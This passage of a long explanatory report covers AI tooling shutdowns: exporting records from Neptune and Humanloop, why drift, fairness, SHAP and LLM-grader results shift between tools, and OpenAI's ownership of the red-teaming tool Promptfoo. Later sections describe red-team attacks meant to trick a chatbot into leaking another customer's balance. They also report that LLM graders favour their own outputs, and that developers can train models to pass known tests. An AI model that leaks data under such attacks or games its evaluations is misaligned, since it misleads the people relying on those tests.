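The time an export takes is the amount of data divided by the download speed. Suppose the lender's hosted service holds 6 terabytes (6 million megabytes) of loan records, test results and saved models, and the lender can download 10 megabytes a second. The download takes 600,000 seconds, or about seven days. If a rush of other customers cuts the speed to a quarter, it takes about 28 days. The figures are invented, but they show how an export can take the "days to weeks" that Neptune warned of.

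The lender also needs to allow ten days before the download to find out what the service holds, get the security team's approval and set up storage, and seven days afterwards to check the copy.

| Data | Speed | Download | With preparation and checking | Within 53 days? | Within 92 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 terabytes | 10 MB a second | 7 days | 24 days | Yes | Yes |
| 6 terabytes | 2.5 MB a second | 28 days | 45 days | Yes | Yes |
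| 60 terabytes | 10 MB a second | 69 days | 86 days | No | Yes |
| 60 terabytes | 2.5 MB a second | 278 days | 295 days | No | No |

Real exports can be slower than this, because a service may take longer to send a million small records than one large file of the same total size. Neptune advised customers with many runs to split the work by date and run several exports at once, and those with a lot of data to use several machines. It also suggested leaving out data they did not need. The lender could export its approved models and their test results first and its abandoned experiments last.

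The work of checking the copy is easy to underestimate. Neptune's program could print a summary of the copy, showing the number of projects and runs, the types of data and some basic statistics. This would reveal a missing project but probably not a file with the wrong contents. *What Neptune Got Right (And How to Keep It)* (Baviskar, 2026) recommends comparing step counts, tags and logged files as well as the main curves. The lender can also recalculate a figure it already knows. If the copied applications and reference data give a drift index of 0.17 for March, as the original report did, the lender has good reason to trust that part of the copy.

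Customers have to finish all of this before the shutdown, because afterwards they can't replace a bad file with a new copy of the original. A Neptune customer who needed 28 days for a slow download and a week for checking had to start by 29 January to be ready on 5 March.

Loading the exported copy into another tool can lose detail even when the export was perfect. Neptune's program could send data to several competitors, each with its own limits. For each series of measurements, ZenML received only the lowest, highest and final values and the number of readings. It received no text logs. Pluto, made by Baviskar's company Trainy, received only every fiftieth measurement unless the customer changed a setting. A customer who wants to keep the evidence should therefore keep the exported files as well.

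Replacing the monitoring takes longer than saving the evidence. Suppose the lender needs the same ten days to prepare and then 30 to choose and buy another tool, which would be quick for a bank. The lender has 40 alerts, and an analyst needs half a day to set up and test each one, so rebuilding them takes 20 working days, or four weeks. The lender then runs both tools side by side for 30 days to compare a full month of results. The total is 98 days, six more than Neptune gave. A second analyst would cut the rebuilding to two weeks and the total to 84 days.

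Under Humanloop's 53-day timetable, the same lender would not have started rebuilding its alerts until 40 days had passed. Even with two analysts, it would have finished a day after the service closed, with no time to run the old and new tools side by side.

Three months' notice is enough time to save the evidence unless the archive is very large or the download very slow. The lender can replace the monitoring in that time only if it starts at once, buys quickly and can spare the staff. Neptune's notice period included Christmas and Humanloop's included August, when many of the people who approve purchases were probably away.

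Two competitors selling replacements for Humanloop promised its customers quick migrations. LangWatch's *Humanloop Is sunsetting* (2025) offered a migration in "less than a day", including rebuilt evaluations, while Weights & Biases' *Humanloop is Sunsetting* said customers could be "fully operational in weeks". A day may be enough to connect a small application to a new service, but a bank's purchasing and security checks alone would usually take longer.

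### What customers are known to have lost

There is no known published case of an organisation failing an audit, or being penalised by a regulator, because Neptune or Humanloop had deleted its records. No customer has given a detailed public account of losing data in either closure.

The closest thing to a report of an actual loss comes from a competitor of Neptune. Trainy's *Pluto* describes customers who "started panicking about losing years of experiment history" when they heard that Neptune was closing, and calls the migration rushed and hard to verify. This describes only the fear of a loss, and Trainy was advertising its own product. The surviving copy of the discussion of BillinghamJ's post about Humanloop has six replies. Five promoted the writer's own product, and none described a loss.

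A closure outside AI shows how customers can lose their work. Camunda, which makes software for managing business processes, closed a hosted tool for drawing diagrams of them. In Camunda's forum thread *End of Life Notification for Cawemo SaaS Service*, a customer whose company had paused its project returned to find dozens of diagrams gone. Camunda replied that it had sent many notices over several months and extended the deadline by two months. None of the notices had reached this customer. More notice would not have helped much, because nobody at the customer's company was using the tool or, apparently, reading the emails about it.

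Assurance records are especially likely to be lost when a hosted service closes. By the time a shutdown notice arrives, the team that trained a credit model may have moved on to other work, and the person named on the account may have left. The notice also doesn't go to the auditor who will want the records in two years.

The lack of documented failures is therefore only weakly reassuring. Organisations rarely publicise gaps in their records, many will not discover a gap until someone asks for a particular file, and Neptune closed only nine months ago. But many of its users were researchers whose experiments no regulator was likely to examine, and customers who acted on the warnings had a working export program. Most of the important records may well have survived.

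### Why vendors delete the data

Vendors that close have good reasons not to keep their customers' records. Humanloop's logs could contain anything people had typed into its customers' applications, including medical or financial details. Once the engineers have left for Anthropic or OpenAI, nobody remains to protect such records from thieves. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must delete or return it when the service ends, whichever the customer chooses. Weights & Biases' *Anthropic acquires Humanloop* says that Humanloop was removing the data "to maintain privacy", though Humanloop's own email gave no reason.

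Some of Neptune's customers had a further reason to want their data deleted. They trained large models and so competed with OpenAI, which could have learned from their records what they had tried and what had worked. Neptune promised not to transfer customers' content or personal information to OpenAI. It also offered to delete data early on request, which would make that promise easier to believe.

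These reasons justify deleting the data, but they do not require the vendor to do so as soon as the service stops. Neptune remained fully usable until the shutdown, so a team that missed every announcement might not have noticed the closure until its software failed to connect. By then, Neptune was already deleting the records.

OpenAI planned the closure of Evals, its own hosted testing product, differently. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gave notice on 3 June 2026, made existing tests read-only on 31 October and scheduled the shutdown for 30 November, 180 days after the notice. A team that tried to edit a test in November would have noticed a problem while it could still read its old results. But OpenAI gave less help with moving. Its guide, OpenAI (2026), explains how to recreate tests by hand in Promptfoo, where new runs are separate from the old ones. It also warns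 customers to check any rebuilt grader, the part that scores the answers, before relying on it.

A vendor could combine an export program like Neptune's with a read-only month like OpenAI's. It would have to pay for its servers and keep them secure for another month, which may be hard for a start-up whose staff are leaving. But OpenAI reportedly paid up to $400 million in shares for Neptune, and a buyer that can spend that much could cover the cost of the extra month.

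## Why a replacement tool can give different results

Suppose the lender copied all its records before its hosted service closed, checked the copy and loaded it into a new tool. The old tool reported a drift index of 0.17 for March. The new tool reports 0.02 for the same applications and reference period. The results differ because the old tool sorted incomes into three bands, while the new one combines low and middle incomes and uses two. The lender's limit is 0.1, so the old tool raised an alert for March and the new one would not have.

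### How bins change a drift index

Both figures are population stability indexes (PSI). If r is the share of reference cases in a bin, such as an income band, and c is the share of current cases, the formula is:

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) ln(cᵢ/rᵢ)

| Income bin | Reference share | Current share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Third | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
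| Highest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |

The total is about 0.42, which is a large shift. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) gives the customary limits, by which a population is stable below 0.1 and has shifted above 0.25. But if the tool merges the two lower bins and the two upper bins, each half holds 50% of applicants in both periods and the index is 0. Two wide bins cannot show that applicants have moved from the extremes towards the middle. Merging bins can lower the index but never raise it.

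Vendors set different defaults. Arize's *Data Distribution Visualization* describes up to ten bins, with narrow ones around the median and a wide one at each end, and warns that changing the bins changes the PSI. DataRobot's *Data Drift tab* describes 13: ten across the range of the training data, two for values outside that range and one for missing values. In Domino Data Lab's *Supported binning methods*, the software sets the number of bins automatically, up to 20, and adds another for values outside the training range. DataRobot's default limit is 0.15, so the lender's 0.17 would still trigger an alert there, but 0.12 would not.

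How a tool handles missing values can matter as much as how it sets the bins. Suppose 2% of applicants used to leave the income field blank and 12% do now, but the reported incomes are distributed as before. A tool that gives blanks their own bin reports a PSI of 0.19, while one that drops them reports 0. Evidently AI, which makes open-source monitoring software, drops them by default and recommends a separate test for blanks.

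The PSI cannot be calculated with an empty bin, because the formula would require dividing by zero or taking its logarithm. The free library rapidstats replaces an empty share with 0.0001 unless the user chooses another value. If a bin had no applicants in the reference period and has 2% now, it adds 0.105 to the PSI. With 0.001 as the replacement, it adds 0.057. DataRobot and Domino reserve bins for values outside the training range, and these bins are always empty in the training data, so the choice of replacement value could determine whether an alert goes out. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single bin can dominate the PSI and cause false alarms.

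A replacement may not use PSI. For numeric data, Evidently defaults to a significance test when there are 1,000 or fewer reference rows, and a *low* score means drift. With more rows, it defaults to a distance measure, and a *high* score means drift. An analyst who kept the old rule, "alert above 0.1", without checking which score the tool used could get alerts in months when applicants hadn't changed and miss the months when they had.

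Even the written settings may not describe what a tool did. In May 2026, a programmer with the username jbbqqf reported in *fix(stattests): honor n_bins in get_binned_data for numeric features* that part of Evidently's code ignored the number of bins users had asked for. In the test data, requests for 5, 10, 30 or 50 bins would all produce about 11. The proposed repair would make the default 30, as intended. With 500 applicants in each sample and no real change between them, chance alone gives an average PSI of roughly 0.04 with 11 equally filled bins and 0.12 with 30. So although the repair would be correct, it could set off false alerts at a limit of 0.1.

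### Passing one fairness test and failing another

Suppose the lender also offers a premium card and approves 12% of the men who apply and 9% of the women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The difference is three percentage points, which is within a limit of five. If the old tool tested the ratio and the new one tests the difference, the alert disappears on the day of the switch, although the lender treats women as it did before.

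The lender might not notice this if it tries the new tool only on its main loan. That loan has approval rates of 60% and 45%, so its ratio is also 0.75, but the difference is 15 points. It therefore fails both tests, and the two tools appear to agree.

Ratios and differences can also rank products in opposite orders. Approval rates of 60% and 50% give a difference of ten points and a ratio of 0.83, which is worse than the premium card by difference but better by ratio. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) shows the same effect with five face-recognition systems, whose ranking changes depending on whether the comparison uses differences or ratios.

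The user must also tell the tool which outcome is favorable. If someone sets the new tool to count refusals, the premium card's rates become 88% and 91%, and their ratio of 0.97 passes the four-fifths test. This mistake is easy to make with credit models because many of them predict default. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), both lending models predict default, so a ratio above 1 is unfavorable to minority applicants. The paper treats a difference below ten points as broadly acceptable, but calls this a research convention with no legal force. A lender that simply accepted such a limit from a new vendor would relax its policy without deciding to.

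### Why two tools explain the same refusal differently

SHAP estimates how a model would score an applicant if a detail such as debt were unknown. It fills in debts from other people's records, called the background data, and averages the resulting scores. The explanation therefore always compares the applicant with the people in those records.

A simple credit model subtracts one point for every £1,000 of debt and five points for every missed payment. An applicant who owes £20,000 and has missed two payments is refused. If the people in the background data owe £5,000 on average and have missed no payments, debt accounts for 15 of the applicant's lost points and missed payments for 10. If they owe £14,000 on average, debt accounts for only six, and missed payments become the main reason for the refusal. If they owe £25,000 on average, debt counts in the applicant's favour by five points.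 The model and the applicant are the same in all three cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral point of comparison, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally.

Tools may also use different methods. LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, scores them all, and fits a simple formula to the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted for the refusal under one method and against it under another. The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records, ten of the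 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, which had more inputs to rank. Separately, the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

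In a newer credit study, SHAP and LIME agreed more on which inputs matter than on their order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a model on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two tools shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. Some of the gap may come from sampling, because the SHAP ranking averaged 100 applicants and the LIME ranking 50.

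Results can differ even when the replacement tool uses the same method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on each applicant, with the model fixed and a new random sample of 100 background cases each time. On a large credit dataset, the leading input for a neural network differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Neural networks were the type of model whose top three inputs changed most often. On two smaller datasets, one of them the German loans, the usual leading input stayed first about 96–97% of the time. The attributions themselves changed very little, so inputs with nearly equal scores were swapping places. This matters little to an engineer who looks at the sizes of the attributions, but a good deal to a refused applicant whose letter lists only the top reasons.

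Hwang and colleagues found that summarising the background data into a few typical cases and reusing them made runs much more consistent with one another, but the answers often differed from those from the full background data. A new tool that always gives the same explanation may have been set up this way.

Small losses of detail in the copied data can also change the results. If an export groups ages into bands, the model may make nearly all the same decisions while the explanations change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested this by grouping one input, age, into bands. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45–94% of cases SHAP's attribution changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same.

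### When one language model grades another

Suppose the lender has a chatbot. Every month, the lender's tool sends 1,000 of the chatbot's answers to a second language model with instructions for grading them, and the lender tracks the share that pass. If the vendor replaces the grading model, that share can jump even though the chatbot has not changed.

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how much results change between versions of a model by giving old and new versions the same texts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked models whether to accept scientific papers. A later version of Claude Opus accepted about 95 fewer of 183 papers than an earlier version did, a fall of 52 percentage points. Between two versions of Gemini, the share accepted fell by 53 points on 60 papers. Running the same version again changed the verdict on five papers at most, so chance cannot explain the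 falls.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used 348 research proposals and three families of open models, whose exact versions they could keep fixed. They found three kinds of change, each of which needs a different remedy:

- The new Qwen model was mostly just more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. A correction can bring the average back into line.
- The new Gemma model was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Its average hardly moved, and no single correction works for both ends, so the user has to score the old items again or keep the old grader.
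- The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. The user should not deploy it for that task.

If a user had picked the best 30% of proposals with each version, 37% of the selection would have changed with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Part of this is noise, because even an unchanged version picks a somewhat different set each time. Beyond that noise, the new version added 12 points of change with Qwen, 35 with Gemma and 14 with Mistral.

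The wording of the instructions also matters. When Zhang and Yang rephrased the Mistral prompt without changing its meaning, the new version of the model spread its scores more widely, while the old version behaved as before. A vendor can also make a grader stricter on purpose. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitates an unannounced policy change by keeping the same model and adding an instruction to choose the lower score when in doubt. A customer who sees only the monthly pass rate could easily blame the chatbot for a drop caused by the stricter grader.

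Some upgrades barely change a grader's accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model on four sets of existing human judgements. On the three sets that ask which of two answers is better, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points from one release to the next. But two equally accurate graders can make mistakes on different answers, and the material tested in research papers is very different from customer service. The lender would have to test a new grader on its own chatbot's answers.

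### How to change tools and keep the series

The lender should begin by freezing its definitions while it can still see them in the old tool.

| Measure | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Drift | Reference rows, bin edges, treatment of blanks and empty bins, period covered, limit |
| Fairness | Formula, groups, which outcome counts as good, which applications count, limit |
| Feature attribution | Method and software version, background rows, random seed, number of samples |
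| Grading by a language model | Exact model version, full prompt, scale, pass mark, rule for unreadable replies |

A customer can more easily keep a definition it has written itself. Arthur's *Population Stability Index (PSI) Metrics* shows customers how to write the index as a database query, with bins from a fixed reference dataset. A lender that has such a query can run it elsewhere with few changes. Shared formats can move records between tools, but a record of an applicant's income does not include the bins used to calculate the index.

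Next, the lender replays old data through the new tool, using the frozen definitions. The result for March should be 0.17. The lender needs to test more than one month, including quiet months and months with alerts, because two methods can agree by accident. For fairness, it should include every product and try several approval cut-offs, as *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) does to measure how far fairness metrics conflict. For attributions, it should first run the old tool several times on the same applicants, because a difference between the tools means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same tool.

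A replay tests the calculation, but not the live connection to the loan system. To test the connection, the lender runs both tools in parallel on new applications. It may find that the new tool misses applications made by phone, or counts applications from the last evening of a month in the following month. The 30 days of parallel running in the earlier timetable would produce only one monthly drift figure from each tool, so the lender needs the replay to compare figures for other months.

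To reconcile the results, the lender changes one setting at a time. Suppose the old tool gave 0.17 for March and the new one gives 0.12. With the old income bands, the new tool gives 0.15, and when it also counts blanks it gives 0.17. The lender now knows what caused the whole difference and can decide which settings to keep. Most tools allow such changes. Evidently AI, for example, offers more than 20 drift methods and lets customers add their own. If a gap remains, an analyst can calculate the figure in a spreadsheet to find out which tool departs from the definition. Sometimes it will be the old one, as the fault with Evidently's bins suggests.

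Zhang and Yang propose a cheap trial for grading models, using about 200 calls on a small set of typical items. It checks whether the scores have bunched together, then whether their order has changed, and only then whether the average has moved. They set the limits for these checks after seeing much of their data, but then tested the procedure on two more pairs of models. The procedure indicated that a correction would be enough for the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The two versions placed 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off before the correction, and 19% after it. A lender that needs individual verdicts to match would have to regrade the old answers.

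Finally, the lender marks the changeover date on its charts, keeps both sets of figures for the overlap, and records the reasons for any remaining gap. If it recalculates earlier months by the new method, it should keep the original figures beside the new ones. Otherwise, an auditor checking the March alert, which an analyst closed based on a figure of 0.17, would find only the recalculated 0.02 and wonder why there had been an alert.

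PSI has faults. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that a tiny change can move a population over the limit from "stable" to "unstable". A lender may well want to adopt a better measure when it changes tools, but it is safer to move PSI to the new tool first and replace it a few months later. If the lender changes the tool and the measure in the same week and the figures jump, it will struggle to tell whether the cause is the tool, the measure or its applicants.

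### What the lender cannot rebuild later

Once the old service has gone, the lender can no longer run the two tools in parallel. It can still replay old data through the new tool and compare the results with its saved reports, but it cannot test the old tool on cases those reports do not cover. If nobody wrote down the income bands, an analyst can try different ones until the new tool reproduces the March figure of 0.17. Several sets of bands may produce that figure but give different results for April. Saved reports from more months would narrow the choice.

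How much the lender can recalculate depends on the detail it kept. If it has the individual applications, it can calculate any drift index. If it has only a report of the share in each of three bands, it can merge bands but not split them, so it can't tell whether applicants moved within the middle band. No formula can convert an old PSI of 0.17 alone into a new one, because data sets with the same old PSI can have different new ones. In the four-bin example, 0.42 becomes 0, but other data with the same 0.42 would give a different result.

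Explanations are harder to reproduce. Without the background rows and the random seed, the lender can generate a new explanation of the March refusal but cannot show how the old tool produced the reasons it gave the applicant. The saved explanation is then the only evidence of what the applicant could have been told.

When a model grades the answers, the lender depends on both the tool's vendor and the company that runs the grading model, which may retire that model even if the tool survives. The lender can have a new model regrade all the old answers to get a consistent series, but it cannot find out how the old model would have graded newer answers. Any details that nobody logged are also lost. Yang and colleagues had this problem in an experiment in which pairs of models debated which of two answers was better. When the software could not read a model's first reply, it recorded a vote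 for answer A. The researchers had saved the votes but not the replies, so they could not tell how many of those votes for A were real without rerunning the experiment. They still had the models they needed to rerun it, but a customer of a service that has closed might not.

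## When an AI developer owns the tool used to test its models

When OpenAI closed its testing product, Evals, it recommended that customers move to Promptfoo, a program for testing applications built on language models. OpenAI had bought the company that makes Promptfoo three months before announcing the closure. A lender that took the advice might use Promptfoo to decide whether to build its chatbot on a model from OpenAI or from a competitor such as Anthropic. OpenAI would then own both the test and one of the models being tested.

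### Three kinds of independence

People who call a test independent may mean that the developer did not pay for it, does not control the tool, or cannot see the results. A test can be independent in one of these ways but not another. For example, a university laboratory might use a public grant to test OpenAI's model with OpenAI's software, or an audit firm might take OpenAI's money but write all its own tests.

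Payment affects how willing testers are to report bad news, because an unhappy client may not hire them again. Whoever controls the tool can influence which questions it includes, what counts as a pass, and whether it will still exist next year. A developer that can see the results can fix the faults they reveal, but it can also train its next model to pass the same test. If the results are for a competitor's model, the developer learns where that model is weak.

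A sale can change all three while the software stays the same. Suppose the lender uses the free version of Promptfoo, including the parts that run on Promptfoo's servers.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Lender pays its own costs; Promptfoo pays for the free use of its servers | Lender's costs are the same; a company that OpenAI owns pays for the servers |
| Who controls the tool | A start-up with no model of its own to sell | OpenAI |
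| Who can see the results | Lender, and Promptfoo if its servers do the grading | Lender, and a company that OpenAI owns if its servers do the grading |

### What OpenAI bought and what it promised

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March 2026. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that the two-year-old company had 23 staff, 130,000 developers using its tool each month, and customers at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. Neither company disclosed the price, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* reports that investors had valued Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025. Both companies said the sale still had to meet the usual closing conditions. In an update dated 16 March, Promptfoo told users that it had joined OpenAI.

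OpenAI (2026) promised to keep building the open-source project and planned to put Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Webster and D'Angelo added that Promptfoo would keep supporting models from a range of providers and serving existing customers. OpenAI did not name a licence in its announcement, but The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that OpenAI also committed to keeping the existing licence. This is the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Neither company said how long its promises would last.

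They have kept these promises so far. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a new version on 28 May, nearly three months after the announcement, and further code changes in June. The licence was still MIT. In August, Promptfoo still offered its free version, along with paid versions that run on its own servers or the customer's. Its guides still explain how to test competitors' models, and one uses an Anthropic Claude model as its example grader.

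Promptfoo may give customers who moved from Evals more independence. Evals could also test other developers' models, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains, so it had the same conflict of interest. Its tests and results were on OpenAI's platform, while Promptfoo users keep their tests in a file and can run them on their own machines. Only customers who had chosen Promptfoo because no AI developer owned it lost something.

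The end of Evals also shows that an owner can affect testing without changing the tests. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, warns that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed, because a company's automatic release process may still approve the new version. A lender can guard against this by having the process treat a missing result as a failure.

### Who can see a Promptfoo result

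Promptfoo's ordinary tests run on the user's machine. The program sends questions directly to the model's provider and, according to Promptfoo's *Frequently asked questions*, stores the results locally unless the user turns on sharing.

Red teaming is different. It means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, for example by trying to trick the lender's chatbot into revealing another customer's balance. Something has to write the attacks, send them to the chatbot and grade its replies. The lender's machine always does the sending, but Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* describes several arrangements for the writing and grading:

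- If the lender has no OpenAI key or login, Promptfoo's servers do both. They receive a description of the chatbot's purpose, the attacks, the chatbot's replies and the grading criteria.
- If the lender supplies an OpenAI key, OpenAI's models do the work through the lender's own account.
- If the lender sets up another provider or a model on its own machines, neither company needs to receive the replies, provided the lender also avoids Promptfoo's hosted features.

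Before the sale, the first arrangement sent the material to an independent start-up. That start-up now belongs to OpenAI, so a user who accepts either of the first two arrangements lets OpenAI or its subsidiary do the grading.

The third arrangement doesn't cover Promptfoo's tests for bias, harmful content and problems specific to finance, which need Promptfoo's servers. These are among the tests a lender would most want, and it would have to buy the on-premise version to run them without sending anything out. The free version also has a limit of 10,000 attacks a month, which the owner can change.

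Promptfoo's *Privacy Notice* (2026), updated four days after the announcement, allows the company to disclose personal information to other companies in its corporate group. The notice covers consumers and excludes data that Promptfoo handles for business customers, so a lender has to check its own contract for a rule against passing test results to OpenAI's model developers.

How much this ownership matters depends on who is testing which model. A lender whose chatbot runs on an OpenAI model already sends its customers' questions to OpenAI every day, so its test results reveal little more. A competitor testing an unreleased model has far more to lose. Promptfoo advertises that both OpenAI and Anthropic use it. Anthropic can protect itself by running the tests locally, but since March 2026 a mistake in the settings could send its model's failures to a company owned by its main competitor.

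### What competitors lost when Neptune and Humanloop closed

Neptune and Humanloop raise less concern about future results because both services closed, leaving OpenAI, which bought Neptune, and Anthropic, which hired Humanloop's staff, with no new customer results to see. The danger was in the records the two vendors already held. Customers had to trust Neptune's promise not to pass their content to OpenAI and Humanloop's promise to delete it, since an outsider cannot easily confirm that a file has been deleted.

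Competing developers lost a neutral supplier when OpenAI acquired Neptune. Neptune said leading AI labs used its product to monitor models during training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, planned to "integrate their tools deep into our training stack". Competitors learned that they would lose the tool on the same day that OpenAI gained it. They could still write their own or buy another, so the loss mainly added to their expenses.

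Humanloop's customers lost a neutral tool for comparing the models they built on. The loss mattered less to Anthropic's competitors, unless their customers had been using Humanloop to choose their models over Anthropic's.

### What happened to CrowdTangle

OpenAI has owned Promptfoo for less than a year, while Facebook owned CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread on social media, for nearly eight years. Facebook bought it in 2016 and gave free access to publishers and later to researchers. For several years, those were better terms than an independent CrowdTangle could have offered.

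The conflict came when outsiders used the tool to criticise its owner. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, began using CrowdTangle to publish daily lists of the Facebook links that drew the most reactions, comments and shares. Right-wing commentators often filled the lists. Facebook's executives objected, fairly, that the lists didn't show how many people had seen a post, but outsiders had no access to view counts at the time. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, and CrowdTangle stopped accepting new users in early 2022. The company, by then called Meta, closed the tool on 14 August 2024, twelve weeks before a US presidential election.

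Meta offered researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University compared the two tools in 2024 and judged the library less transparent and less accessible than CrowdTangle. Academics and non-profit researchers could apply to use it, but most commercial newsrooms could not, and users had to do much of their analysis in an environment Meta controlled. The library did add comments and view counts, which CrowdTangle had lacked and which would have settled the argument over Roose's lists. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's procedures for giving researchers public data were too burdensome under EU law.

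The replacement held better data than CrowdTangle, but fewer people could see it. The main complaint against Facebook was that it let CrowdTangle decline and then decided who could use the replacement, not that it had falsified CrowdTangle's figures.

CrowdTangle is an imperfect comparison for Promptfoo because it depended on data that only Facebook had, so nobody could have kept it going without Facebook's permission. Promptfoo can test any model that accepts questions, and its users already have copies of the code. OpenAI could close the servers and abandon the project, but it could not stop lenders from running the versions they have.

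### Whether ownership biases the results

The case against OpenAI's ownership is that the company could gain by using the test to make its own models look safer or its competitors' look worse. OpenAI controls the test, the results affect which models companies choose, and OpenAI earns money when they choose its models.

Owning Promptfoo gives OpenAI an opportunity to bias the tests, but no published study has shown that it has done so. Rigging them would also be risky. Promptfoo's customers include security teams, who are unusually likely to check, and OpenAI wants banks to run its agents, so it would suffer badly if they found that it had rigged the safety tests.

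But a test can favour one model without anybody rigging it. Suppose the lender attacks two models 1,000 times each, with half the attacks aimed at extracting private data and half at getting forbidden financial advice. The data attacks succeed 2% of the time against OpenAI's model and 6% of the time against the competitor's. The advice attacks succeed 10% of the time against OpenAI's model and 4% of the time against the competitor's.

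| Mix of attacks | OpenAI's model gives way | Competitor's model gives way | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on private data, 500 on advice | 60 times | 50 times | Competitor's |
| 700 on private data, 300 on advice | 44 times | 54 times | OpenAI's |

These figures are invented, but every attack in the example is genuine and every reply gets the correct grade. The example only requires that the developers spent more of their time on private data, perhaps because OpenAI's customers worry about it most. Slow support for a competitor's new model could have a similar effect. This kind of neglect seems a more likely danger than fraud, and it also happened to CrowdTangle.

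There is better evidence of bias in the models that do the grading. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that language models can score their own text above text that human readers consider equally good. Promptfoo picks its default grader according to the user's credentials, so a lender with only an OpenAI key will probably have an OpenAI model grading OpenAI's answers. This would be true whoever owned Promptfoo, and the lender can choose a different grader.

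Outsiders could test whether Promptfoo's scoring has changed since the sale. They would score the same saved answers from OpenAI's and other developers' models with the last version from before 9 March and the newest version, using the same grading model for both. If only OpenAI's scores rose, they could find the code change responsible. They could not do this for the tests that run on Promptfoo's servers, because nobody outside the company can run the servers as they were in March.

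### Open code, expert developers and several tools

The usual defence of Promptfoo is that anyone can read its code. This is a good defence of the ordinary tests, since any user could see a hidden rule that favoured OpenAI, and The Next Web counts more than 248 contributors to the project. It is weak for the bias and finance tests, where the code on the lender's machine requests the attacks from a server the lender cannot inspect. Reading the code would also not reveal the problem in the table above, because nothing in the table is false.

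Another defence is that developers know their own models best. Webster and D'Angelo expect to benefit from OpenAI's research on how its models work, and they may well find weaknesses that an independent company would miss. If they do, the tool could test OpenAI's models more severely than anyone else's. OpenAI can also repair those weaknesses before a model goes on sale. That makes the model safer against the attacks in the tool, but its score becomes a weaker guide to how it will handle other attacks. Competitors can train against the published tests too, but they cannot see how the attacks that come from the servers are made.

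This knowledge is most useful when OpenAI tests its own products. People don't expect a company's internal testing to be independent, and OpenAI should use the best tools it can buy. The conflict of interest arises when someone presents the results as an outside check. A lender that uses Promptfoo to find faults in its own chatbot is also doing internal testing, and those faults are worth fixing regardless of who owns the tool. The lender should be more careful when it uses the results to choose between developers or gives them to a regulator as evidence that OpenAI's model is safe.

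Customers can also use more than one tool. Langfuse, owned by the database company ClickHouse, publishes a guide to moving Promptfoo tests into its product. Simple checks, such as whether an answer contains a required warning, become short pieces of code, and a language model still handles the graded checks. The lender would have to maintain two sets of tests, and it would gain little independence if both tools used the same OpenAI grader. It could reasonably run all its tests in one tool and repeat a sample in the other, with a grader from a different developer.

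### What the rules for financial auditors would require

Accountants have dealt with conflicts of interest for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year, and in 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors of listed companies.

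Those companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now chooses the firm and oversees its work. The firm may not keep the client's books or design its financial systems, because it would then be checking its own work. The partner in charge must step down from the audit after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. Separate rules forbid the firm to invest in the client, and a public board inspects its audits. Under rules like these, OpenAI could not own a firm that audited it.

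OpenAI has adopted some similar safeguards for outside researchers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations to assess OpenAI's models and safety measures from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The assessment protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The assessors work in a secure environment at OpenAI, so they still depend on it for access.

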